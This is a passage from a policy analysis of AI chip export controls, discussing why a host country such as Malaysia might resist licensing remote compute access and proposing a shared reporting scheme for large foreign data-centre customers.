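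A government such as Malaysia's might also reasonably object that the United States has not accepted the same rule for its own data centres. A Malaysian minister could hardly explain to operators in Johor why they needed a licence to serve a customer that an American competitor could apparently serve from Virginia without one. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS used the new power at home, this objection would no longer apply.

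The host country may also doubt that any bargain would last. BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, and its November rule took effect before the public could comment. A country that passed a law in exchange for easier access to chips would want that access in writing, with some protection if a later administration reversed the policy.

A group of states could make joining easier by requiring only reporting at first. Members would record every foreign customer above a certain size, whatever its nationality, and share the records. Each government would still decide whom to refuse. Malaysia is already considering collecting some of this information about its data centres. Reporting alone would not stop the Chinese laboratory from renting 2,000 chips, but an authority that knew about the missile could use the records to find the provider and write to it.
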